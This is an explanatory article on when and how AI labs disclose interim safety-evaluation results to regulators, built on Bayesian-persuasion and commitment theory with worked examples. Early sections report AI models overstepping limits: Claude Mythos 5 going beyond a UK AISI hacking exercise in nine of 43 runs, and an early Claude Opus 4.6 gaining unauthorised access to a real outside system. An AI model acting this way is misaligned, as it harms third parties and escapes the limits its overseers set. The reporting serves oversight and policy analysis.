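# Interim safety-evaluation disclosures to regulators: whether an AI lab can bind itself to a schedule, and whether the anti-revelation principle makes that unnecessary

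## Staged safety evaluations and who learns their results

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests whether the model could do serious harm. The companies that build the most capable models, known as labs, run evaluations at several points in development and bring in outside testers for some of them. Regulators therefore learn the results in instalments, some required by law and others promised by labs. An interim disclosure is a set of evaluation results that a regulator receives before the testing is finished or before the regulator has made its own decision. A disclosure schedule fixes in advance the dates or stages of development at which the lab must hand over results. The subject lies between AI governance and information economics, the study of what people choose to reveal and how others act on it.

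A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help someone who wanted to cause harm. Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

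A misalignment evaluation instead tests whether a model tends to do things its developers did not intend, such as deceiving its users or working around a restriction. One test may produce evidence of both kinds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to measure its skill. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. But in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

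### The stages of testing

Labs begin testing a model while it is still in training, using saved copies called checkpoints to see where its abilities are heading. The results stay with the lab or a contractor that helped run the test, and sometimes nobody has read them properly. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation because a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic noticed only in August, while assembling records to share with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and published the case in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). For about seven months, the lab could not have told a regulator about the incident because it did not know about it.

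A lab usually uses a new model for its own software and research before selling it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes a review process that comes before such internal use, and it covers models the company had not released. The public received a redacted version. The report disclosed a successor to Mythos 5, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic was already using heavily inside the company, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). METR saw the private version and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

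Governments are most likely to take part in the tests run before a release, as they did with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that make it fit for general use, while Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a method that would broadly defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government testers then had some first-hand results, but only from their own tests.

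Anthropic announced the launch on 9 June 2026 in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and in response Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around the safeguards, and argued that the technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. AISI's findings about the nine runs appeared on 4 August, eight weeks after the launch, and Anthropic's analysis of them appeared on 23 October. When a released model is tested, a public body can thus hold the results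 first and the lab can explain them afterwards, which reverses the usual order.

### What the lab knows and what the regulator decides

At every earlier stage, the lab knows more than outsiders because it has the model months before anyone else and keeps the records. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents like the one in January, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a second look. An outside body could search such an archive only if the lab gave it access.

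The lab also controls much of what outsiders see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but a regulator reading such a review must consider that it could have. Outsiders also know less because companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, which is a premise of California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53. Under the resulting approach, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims.

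The regulator can respond to what it has learned by waiting, asking for more, restricting the model or letting a release stand. The American order of 12 June was an especially blunt restriction. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains.

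The effect of a regulator's delay depends on the legal regime. Under release by default, a lab may put its model on the market unless the regulator steps in, so delay allows the release and tends to suit the lab. Under an approval regime, the lab may not release the model until the regulator agrees, so delay keeps it off the market and tends to cost the lab money.

Frontier AI is mostly released by default, without a licence. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The government asks developers of models above a certain threshold to give it access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Participation is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models'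 hacking powers*, but it is less clear whether a lab could comfortably decline. Hess (2026) raised that doubt in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, shortly before the government completed the framework. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Within a month, Fable 5 was subject to both release by default and government approval. It went on sale without needing a licence, then stayed off the market for 18 days until a government department was satisfied.

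The standard example of approval is a new drug. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), a theoretical paper on persuasion over time, discusses earlier work by Henry and Ottaviani showing that the amount of evidence produced depends heavily on who can decide to stop testing. In one of their models, the company cannot stop testing without abandoning its product, so the approver can withhold approval until it has the amount of evidence it prefers. If the company has the authority to stop, it does so as soon as the evidence is good enough for approval.

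### Beliefs, and why honest reports cannot reassure on average

Economists represent what a regulator knows as a belief, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state of the world. If the only states are "the model is dangerous" and "the model is safe", a single number describes the belief. The regulator starts with a prior belief and, when a report arrives, uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior belief.

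Suppose a regulator believes a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The lab runs a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so the chance of a flag is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A flag raises the regulator's belief in danger to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. A clean result, which has a chance of 0.74, lowers it to 0.02/0.74, or about 3%. Weighted by the chance of each result, the two updated beliefs average 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, the regulator's original 20%.

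Any test result may alarm or reassure the regulator, but if the regulator understands the test's design and the lab reports the result honestly, the regulator cannot expect beforehand that its belief will move in either direction on average. A bare message that "testing continues", which the lab would send whatever it had found, does not move the belief at all. An informative interim report is an interim disclosure that does move it. Reporting only good news does not let the lab shift the regulator's belief on average either, if the regulator knows the lab does this, because it will then treat silence as bad news.

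### How a chosen test can beat full disclosure

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a lab can gain from the design of its tests even when the regulator is rational. The design cannot change the regulator's average belief across possible results. But the regulator acts when its belief after a particular result crosses a threshold, and the lab can choose how often that happens by choosing the test.

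In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant whether or not he is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. (The model assumes that she does what the prosecutor prefers at exactly even odds.) The prosecutor and the judge both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the outcome fully and honestly.

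Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with one that reveals the whole truth she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 for an innocent one, and otherwise returns "innocent". Out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent get a "guilty" result. On seeing that result, the judge puts the chance of guilt at exactly one half and convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The averaging rule still holds, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If the investigation returned "guilty" for any more innocent defendants, her belief after a "guilty" result would fall below one half and she would stop convicting altogether.

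The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge's decisions any more accurate. If she acquitted all 100 defendants without hearing any evidence, she would be right 70 times. With the investigation, she convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right 70 times. Full disclosure would have made her right every time. When the sender chooses the test, even an honest and informative report can fail to improve the recipient's decisions.

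A lab under an approval regime could be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose the regulator initially thinks a model has a 30% chance of being safe, and approves any model that is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous. Under full disclosure, it would approve 30 of 100 such models. If the lab instead used a test that passes all the safe models and three in seven of the dangerous ones, the regulator would approve 60, half of them dangerous. Where models can be released by default, the lab may instead have an incentive to avoid informative tests. If the regulator already thinks a model is probably safe and doesn't plan to intervene, an informative test can only put that favorable decision at risk.

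Real evaluations are messier than the prosecutor's, but labs make similar choices. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes refused a task, which left it unclear whether the model was unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which errs towards overstating the danger. Martino Lena calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer, and notes that nothing requires the company to disclose it as a choice.

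### Two questions about commitment

The prosecutor's advantage depends on a commitment to carry out the chosen investigation and report its outcome honestly. If the prosecutor could report "guilty" after every investigation, the report would carry no information and the judge would acquit everyone. In the example, the law makes this commitment binding, and the commitment needs to cover only one investigation, one report and one verdict.

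A lab's dealings with a regulator go on for months, and a promise about later stages concerns results that do not yet exist. AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch in June 2026. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI prior access, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to hosting outside evaluators inside the company. The questions are whether a lab can bind itself to a disclosure schedule and whether it needs to. Andrew Koh, Sivakorn Sanguanmoo and Weijie Zhong have proved the anti-revelation principle, under which a party that controls information can reach its best outcome without being able to commit to future disclosures, provided that it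 sends informative reports along the way.

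## What a lab would be committing to

A promise to disclose is credible if the lab would keep it when the time came. The lab might keep it because disclosing was still its best choice, or because someone else had made the penalty for breaking it too high. The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, uses the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's names for these two cases. A commitment has motivational credibility if the parties still want to honour it when it falls due. It has imperative credibility if they cannot act otherwise, because someone compels them or because they have given up the power to choose. Ulysses made an imperative commitment when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

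However sincere a lab is when it promises to disclose interim results on schedule, the promise is credible only if the lab would keep it when the results were bad. A lab with clean results will usually be glad to send them, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes that developers may be reluctant to share the results of stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. If a lab would send good results on time but withhold bad ones, nobody would notice the problem during a run of good results.

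### Five promises that sound like one

A lab that says it is "committed to disclosing its safety evaluations" could be promising to report by a set date, to run particular tests, to report their results truthfully, to disclose every test it runs, or to respond in a particular way if the results are bad. It can keep one of these promises and break another.

A lab that commits only to a date can meet it without telling the regulator anything about the model. For example, it could promise a report by 1 March and on that day send a page saying that testing continues. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting evaluations that includes a timeline from the running of a test to the release of its results, showing which audiences received them at each stage. A regulator could use this timeline to check whether a report was on time, but would still have to read the report to learn whether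 it contained anything of value.

A lab can also report a test in full after choosing one that the model was bound to pass. Suppose it promises to publish the results of its biological-weapons evaluation, but runs the evaluation only on a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. Every figure in the report would be true. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, still counts this as selective disclosure, because the model looks less dangerous than it might be if someone got around the safeguards after release. A lab may also prefer not to find out how dangerous its model is. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, modelled a drug company that wants to keep its product on the market, and found that the company may do best at first with noisy trials that have little chance of uncovering harm. They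 call this strategic ignorance, and a company can practise it while honestly reporting everything it learns.

Truthful reporting is another separate promise. A lab might agree on the exact test with the regulator, see the model succeed in 14 of 40 attempts, and report only four successes. Kreutzkamp and Lou (2025), in *Persuasion without ex-post commitment*, studied a sender who can commit to a test but not to an honest report of its outcome. They found that better information lets the sender communicate more precisely but makes its messages harder to believe, so the sender sometimes gains by running a less accurate test. A regulator that cannot rely on a lab's honesty may therefore get less accurate tests as well as doubtful reports.

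A true report of a well-chosen test can also mislead a regulator that does not know about other tests. In the earlier example, one clean result from a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones lowered the regulator's estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to about 3%. Now suppose the lab secretly runs the test three times and sends a clean result if it gets one. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model will produce at least one clean result 27% of the time rather than 10%, and the regulator's estimate after a clean report should be about 6%. A regulator that does not know about the extra runs will still estimate about 3%, roughly half the correct figure.

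Economists have reached different conclusions about how much hidden tests matter to the sender. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender publicly commits to one experiment, then can privately run more and disclose only some of the outcomes. The sender cannot do as well as it would with full commitment if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments it can run, and if it could gain from selective disclosure after its ideal experiment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the sender gathers all its evidence privately and commits to nothing, yet under general conditions it does just as well as with full commitment. Both results concern the sender's payoff. A regulator would also want to know whether hidden tests make its own decisions worse, and a lab doing well despite them is little evidence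 that they don't.

Finally, the lab may promise to act on bad results. If it promised only disclosure, it could send the regulator complete and alarming findings on the promised day and still release the model the next morning. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers state publicly in advance what evidence would signal a substantial increase over a model's expected risk. These statements need not include binding thresholds, but they would make it harder for a lab to decide after seeing a result that the result was unimportant. The anti-revelation principle is about information and does not cover promises about what the lab will do with its model.

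### Why a lab would postpone again

A plan is time-inconsistent if the party that made it would no longer choose it when the time came to carry it out. Promises to disclose information later are prone to this problem.

Suppose a model is already on sale and the regulator would restrict it on present evidence. Each month of waiting adds one unit of expected harm, since the model may be dangerous, while full test results would improve the regulator's decision by four units. The lab earns money for every month the model stays on sale. It promises full results in three months. The regulator waits, because the four-unit improvement outweighs three units of expected harm.

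After three months, the lab's promise has already made the regulator wait. The lab keeps the benefit of that delay whatever it does next, but handing over the results may lead to a restriction. So it says that testing has overrun and promises the results in another three months. The regulator cannot recover the three units it lost by waiting and should ignore them, so it again weighs information worth four units against a further loss of three. If it still believes the lab, it waits. By the sixth month it has lost six units waiting for information worth four, and would have done better to restrict the model on the first day. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022), in *Attention Capture*, describe viewers of online advertisements in much the same position. After sitting through one advertisement, a viewer finds it worthwhile to sit through the next, although she might have been better off never starting.

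A regulator that foresees all this will not believe the first promise. It will restrict the model at once, and the lab will lose three months of sales that it could have kept if it could bind itself. The lab would therefore pay for a way to do so. The commitment gap is the payoff that a party loses because it cannot bind itself to future disclosures.

A lab can break its promise without staying silent. In a two-period version of their model, Orlov and his co-authors suppose that the company never wants the regulator to act, whatever the truth. In the second period, the company chooses its test as the prosecutor did in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, revealing just enough to prevent action as often as possible. The regulator ends up no better off than with no information from the company, so it had no reason to wait for the report. Without commitment, the company does best to release information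 in small amounts whenever the regulator is about to act, which Orlov and his co-authors call pipetting. If the company could commit, it would say nothing for a while and then disclose everything. This better plan requires what they call "ex post suboptimal promises", which the company would rather not keep when they fall due.

The difficulty disappears if the two sides agree often enough. Some drugs may be so harmful that the company would want to withdraw them, and it will then reveal the truth voluntarily. The regulator knows this and is willing to wait. When the conflict of interest is small, the company does as well without commitment as with it. A lab that would suffer badly from releasing a dangerous model, for example through lawsuits, could be in this position. One caution is that in the drug model, public news about the product keeps arriving whatever the company does. *Persuasion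 and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) notes that its framework does not include models that combine such changing conditions with limited commitment, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

Under an approval regime, the lab wants the regulator to act sooner, so it would like to promise not to disclose anything more. If a regulator that is nearly ready to approve a model expects further results next month, it will wait, and the lab will release them early to end the delay. The regulator can anticipate this too, so it waits longer. Orlov and colleagues show that the company in this situation discloses everything immediately and can end up worse off than if it had no information to disclose.

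### Binding the next report or all the later ones

Intertemporal commitment is the power to bind oneself today to what one will disclose later. Within-period commitment covers only the next test and a truthful report of its result. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) clearly relies on intertemporal commitment, since the sender fixes an interim deadline in advance and discloses on that date if the first stage of a two-stage project is still unfinished. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong's result requires much less: commitment for only an instant at a time, as long as the sender can renew it at the next instant.

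Economists who study contracts make a similar distinction between long-term and short-term ones, and usually treat being able to commit only to short-term contracts as a serious handicap. When long-term contracts bind, the revelation principle lets the designer of a scheme consider only arrangements in which people report directly what they know. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) explains that this simplification fails when only short-term contracts bind.

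Within-period commitment at a lab would begin before a test, with a written plan naming the model version, the tasks and the number of attempts. An outside evaluator would then run or watch the test and report the result, whatever it was. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how evaluators could work inside a developer, describes something close to this: the lab gets a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. Anthropic's right to veto publication of METR's review fell short of such a commitment, because a veto lets a lab read the findings before deciding whether to release them.

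A lab could also use a cryptographic commitment, one of the mechanisms that *Evaluation Cards* says reports should mention. The lab would publish a short code computed from the file containing its test plan or results, and anyone who later received the file could check whether it matched the code. This would stop the lab from altering the file unnoticed, but it would not oblige the lab to hand the file over.

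In the theory, a period can be arbitrarily short, but a real evaluation may last weeks, and the lab may see early results on the third day. If they are bad, it could say the test was misconfigured and start again. A lab that promises only to report "the next test" may therefore be tempted to postpone within a single period. Within-period commitment is weaker than a binding schedule, but a lab does not have it automatically.

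Intertemporal commitment would require the lab to give up control for longer. It might sign a contract under which an outside evaluator tests the model after training, before internal use and before release, and sends each result to the regulator without needing the lab's consent. The contract would have to remain binding even if the lab later wanted to cancel it. Orlov and colleagues see a similar motive in drug companies that delegate trials to outside research organisations, because delegation can commit a company to future testing. Their model predicts that outsourced trials are more informative on average than the company's own, but come much later.

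### Promises with a way out

If a lab publishes a disclosure schedule that it may rewrite by written notice, its promise has a loophole. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that a rule has very different effects depending on whether a ruler can readily revise it. In 1604–5 the English Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented the holders of wealth, to change its agreements. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now believed the government's promises.

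By that standard, a lab has no intertemporal commitment if it can change its schedule alone and with immediate effect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that labs do revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally. If a change instead requires 60 days' notice, and someone can enforce the old schedule until then, the lab has bound itself for 60 days at a time. The regulator may also learn something from the notice itself, since cancelling a report shortly before it is due raises the question of what it would have contained.

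A promise with an exception if rivals move first can still bind the lab in every other situation. How well it does so depends largely on who decides whether the exception applies. A regulator can easily check whether a rival has released a model, but not the lab's private judgement that a rival is about to. Halac and Yared (2014) study this trade-off for governments bound by fiscal rules. No rule can provide for every shock, so some discretion may be worth having, but only the government observes the shocks, and it is biased towards spending. An exception about rivals is also weaker when several labs adopt it, because the first lab to release a model frees all the others, and the promises would stop binding as competition became intense.

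"We will report results to the regulator when appropriate" is weaker still. If the lab alone judges what is appropriate, it can never break the promise, and will report exactly when it would have reported anyway. The regulator also can't learn as much from silence. If a report due on 1 March does not arrive, the regulator has grounds for suspicion on 2 March, but "when appropriate" sets no date after which a report is late.

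A lab might instead make a precise promise that outsiders cannot check, such as to report every dangerous-capability test it runs. Outsiders cannot penalise a breach they cannot see, so the promise is credible only if the lab would want to keep it anyway. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on their voluntary commitments to the US government and concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and public verification to influence what companies do. An evaluator with its own access to the lab's records could provide some of that verification.

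## The anti-revelation principle, with a worked example

A lab that could bind itself to a disclosure schedule would gain nothing from informative interim reports. It could do just as well by telling the regulator only to keep waiting until the promised day. This follows from the revelation principle, a classical result about communication that Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges extended to multistage games in 1986. The anti-revelation principle implies the opposite for a lab that cannot bind itself, which can benefit from informative interim reports.

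### Why a committed lab can stay silent

Under the revelation principle, a mediator who has committed to rules for passing messages between the players of a game, however elaborate, could reach the same outcome with a simpler scheme. The players privately report what they know, and the mediator works out what each of them would have done under the original rules and recommends exactly that. A player who lied or disobeyed would only be making a move that was already available under the original rules and that the player had not found worthwhile. Anyone looking for the best achievable outcome can therefore ignore the elaborate schemes.

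Koh and colleagues study a case in which one party controls all the information, so only the recommendations matter. The world is in one of several states, such as "dangerous" or "safe", and the state never changes. At each date the lab chooses a test, whose design may depend on earlier results, and the regulator sees the outcome. The regulator's beliefs over time form a belief path. The lab can choose any belief path in which the regulator's expected belief tomorrow always equals its belief today, an averaging rule that all honest reports obey. The mathematics is the same whether the lab knows the state from the start or learns it from the tests along with the regulator.

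The regulator makes a single irreversible choice: when to stop waiting and what to do then. Both sides may care about the state, the action and the date in almost any combination. Write U(µ, t) for the most the regulator can expect at date t if it holds the belief µ and gets no further information. Write τ for the date at which the lab's plan has the regulator stop. A regulator that has heard only "keep waiting" will obey at date t if

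E[U(µ_τ, τ) | τ > t] ≥ U(E[µ_τ | τ > t], t).

This is the obedience constraint. The left side is the regulator's expected payoff from waiting for the lab's signal and then acting on what it has learned. The right side is its expected payoff from acting at date t, knowing only that the signal has not yet come. The interim surplus is the left side minus the right side, and the plan works only if this surplus is zero or more at every date on which the lab wants the regulator to wait.

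Suppose the lab instead has two different messages that both mean "wait". After one, the regulator is 90% sure that the model is dangerous, and after the other it is 90% sure that the model is safe. A regulator that acted at once would be right nine times in ten, so only a generous promise could persuade it to wait. If the two messages are equally likely and the lab merges them into a bare "keep waiting", a regulator that acted at once would be right only half the time. The average value of waiting is the same as before, because the later disclosures have not changed. Since acting at once is now less attractive, the lab can persuade the regulator to wait with a less generous promise.

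This holds in general because U is convex in the belief, which means that acting on an average of several beliefs never yields a higher payoff than the average payoff from acting on each one separately. A committed lab therefore loses nothing by merging all its interim messages. The resulting plan is a simple recommendation, and the lab only has to choose when the regulator will stop and what the regulator will believe then.

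### How interim reports remove the temptation to postpone

When the lab merges its messages, it keeps the regulator's payoff from acting now as low as possible, but this causes problems if the lab can't commit to its plan. If the regulator has a positive interim surplus at some date, the lab can make the rest of the plan slightly less generous and the regulator will still wait. That is why the lab that promised full results in three months could keep postponing them.

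Under the anti-revelation principle, stated in the November 2025 abstract of Koh and colleagues' paper, informative interim recommendations are both necessary and sufficient for a principal without intertemporal commitment to reach the outcome it would have chosen with commitment. Here, the lab has to tell the regulator enough along the way that acting now becomes exactly as good as waiting. The regulator then gains nothing by waiting, so any less generous plan would make it act at once.

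To see why this is enough, suppose the lab later found a new plan that it preferred and that the regulator would accept. The regulator would accept only if the new plan were worth at least as much to it as acting now, and the lab's reports have made acting now worth as much to it as the old plan. The new plan would therefore be worth at least as much to the regulator as the old one, so the lab could have included it in the original promise without making the regulator less willing to wait. That would have given the lab a promise it preferred, so if the lab started from its best promise, no such plan exists.

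This argument applies only to the lab's best plan. If a lab, perhaps under public pressure, adopts a schedule that is worse for it than another the regulator would have accepted, the lab will still want to change the schedule, however many informative reports it sends.

The method also depends on the fact that nobody can take information back. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that once a report has moved the regulator's belief, any later changes must average out around the new belief. If the lab has raised the regulator's estimate of danger to 75%, a later test might bring it down to 50%, but only if the test's other possible results would push it above 75%. Extra information also cannot make acting less valuable on average. Money is different because, as Koh and Sanguanmoo observe in an earlier version of *Attention Capture*, a party that makes a payment in one period can claw it back in the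 next.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The regulator gets 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, minus 1/4 for each period it waits. The lab gets the square root of the date at which the regulator acts. The lab always prefers a later date, but each extra period is worth less to it than the one before, and it does not care what the regulator decides.

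If the regulator acts at date 0, its expected payoff is 0.5. If it waits for full disclosure at date T, it is certain to choose the right action and gets 1 − T/4, so it is willing to wait as long as T is at most 2. A random disclosure date would also have to average 2 or less, and a lab with a square-root payoff prefers disclosing at date 2 for certain to any random date with that average. The lab's best plan under commitment is therefore to disclose nothing at date 1 and everything at date 2, which gives it √2, or about 1.41. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a fixed date is optimal whenever the party providing information values extra delay less and less and each additional period of waiting lowers the other party's payoff by the same amount.

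At date 1, the regulator is still at even odds, so acting would give it 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while waiting for date 2 would give it 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The interim surplus from waiting is 0.25, exactly what the regulator would lose by waiting one more period. The lab can therefore postpone the disclosure to date 3 and get √3, or about 1.73, instead of 1.41. Disclosure at date 3 is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to the regulator, just enough for it to accept. At date 2, the same calculation would favour postponing to date 4. If the lab can promise only a fixed date with silence until then, the regulator should expect it to keep postponing for ever, so the regulator acts at date 0 and the lab gets nothing.

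Suppose instead that the lab runs a test at date 1 that flags 75% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones. A flag and a clean result are equally likely. A flag raises the regulator's belief in danger to 3/4, and a clean result lowers it to 1/4. Either way, the regulator would be right three times in four if it acted at date 1, so acting then is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Waiting for full disclosure at date 2 is also worth 0.5. If the lab tried to postpone disclosure to date 3, waiting would be worth only 0.25, so the regulator would act at once and the lab would get √1 = 1, less than the 1.41 it gets by disclosing on time.

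The lab also has a reason to run the date-1 test. Under within-period commitment, the lab announces the next test before the regulator decides whether to wait for it. If the lab announced an empty test at date 0, the regulator would expect to reach date 1 with even odds and with the lab free to postpone. That position is worth 0.25 to the regulator, so it would rather take 0.5 immediately.

How long the lab can delay depends on how far the interim report moves the regulator's belief. If the report moved the belief only to 0.6 or 0.4, acting at date 1 would be worth 0.35 and the regulator would keep a surplus of 0.15. The lab could then put off full disclosure to date 3 with 60% probability and still keep the regulator waiting. If the report moved the belief to 0.9 or 0.1, acting would be worth 0.65, so the regulator would stop at date 1 and the lab would lose the second period of delay. At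 3/4 and 1/4 the regulator is indifferent, so the example relies on Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption that an indifferent decision maker waits.

The lab could also leave the regulator with no surplus by revealing everything with probability one half in each period and otherwise revealing nothing. Until the lab reveals, the expected wait is always two more periods, which lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5, while the gain in accuracy raises it by 0.5. But the disclosure date is now random, and the lab's expected payoff is the sum of √k/2^k over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, or about 1.35.

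| Plan | Regulator at date 1, acting now | Regulator at date 1, waiting | Lab's expected payoff at date 0 | Would the lab keep to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, then full disclosure at date 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.41 | No, it would postpone to date 3 |
| Interim report at date 1, full disclosure at date 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | Yes |
| Full disclosure with probability 1/2 each period | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 | Only if it cannot send partial reports |

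The random plan is self-enforcing if the lab can report only everything or nothing, because one half is the smallest probability of disclosure that keeps the regulator waiting. A lab that can send partial reports would abandon the random plan, because the interim report gives it 1.41. Being able to send partial reports is therefore worth about 0.07 to this lab. The regulator expects 0.5 from each plan if the lab carries it out, the same as from acting at date 0.

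If the wait is longer, the lab has to report more often. Suppose each period of waiting lowers the regulator's payoff by only 1/8. Full disclosure can now wait until date 4, for a lab payoff of √4 = 2. To keep the regulator indifferent throughout, the lab must make it 5/8 sure of one state or the other at date 1, 3/4 sure at date 2 and 7/8 sure at date 3. The regulator's confidence rises steadily, but a report can reverse which state it thinks more likely, with probability 1/4 at date 2, 1/6 at date 3 and 1/8 at date 4. Koh and colleagues call such reversals "plot twists", and call the phase in which they occur suspense generation.

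### When "keep waiting" is enough

Interim reports are necessary in this example because the lab's payoff is the square root of the date. Suppose the payoff were instead the square of the date, so that each extra period was worth more than the last. Full disclosure at date 2 would give the lab 4. Disclosing with a probability of one half each period would give it an expected 6, which is the most it could get even with full commitment. Under the random plan, the regulator never has any surplus for the lab to exploit, so the lab can keep to the plan while saying only "keep waiting" until it discloses.

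The word "necessary" in the principle therefore needs a qualification. In the August 2024 version of their paper, Koh and colleagues prove that, for a principal who always prefers a later decision, an optimal simple recommendation is dynamically consistent exactly when the obedience constraint binds (meaning the surplus is zero) at every date before the last possible stopping date. Informative interim reports are needed when the best plan under commitment would leave some surplus at any of those earlier dates.

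The June 2026 version shows how to predict which case applies from the two sides' attitudes to time. If the principal's gain from delay accelerates and the agent's loss from delay does not, as with the lab with the squared payoff, the constraint binds throughout and recommendations alone are enough. If the principal's gain from delay tapers off while the agent's cost of delay rises, and the best plan has no one stop at the very start, the plan begins with a period of pure waiting. An impatient agent has surplus during that period, so the principal needs informative reports to make the plan credible.

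Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, study an online platform that wants to hold the attention of a user who can process only a limited amount of information at a time. The platform's best policy is close to the bare recommendation. It sends rare but decisive signals, and until one arrives the user remains as uncertain as at the start. Here too, the platform earns as much without intertemporal commitment as with it.

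The agent may still learn something from a bare recommendation. Koh and colleagues return to the prosecutor from *Bayesian Persuasion*, who now also gains from a longer trial because publicity makes a late conviction more valuable. The judge dislikes delay. As before, 30 defendants in 100 are guilty, and the prosecutor begins with an investigation that clears 40 and leaves the judge at even odds about the other 60. But the prosecutor now keeps looking for an alibi, with just enough chance of finding one to make the wait worthwhile for the judge.

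The judge becomes more convinced of the defendant's guilt as long as no alibi turns up. If she gains 1 from a correct verdict and loses 1 per unit of time, her belief after a time t is 0.5 × e^t, or about 61% after 0.2 units. By the averaging rule, a prosecutor who ended the trial then would convict about 49 defendants in 100 instead of 60, but later and with more publicity. The prosecutor should stop when the extra publicity no longer makes up for the lost convictions. Until then, the judge hears only that the trial continues, but this raises her belief in the defendant's guilt because an alibi would have ended the trial. A regulator could likewise learn from "testing continues" if it knew that certain findings would have stopped the tests.

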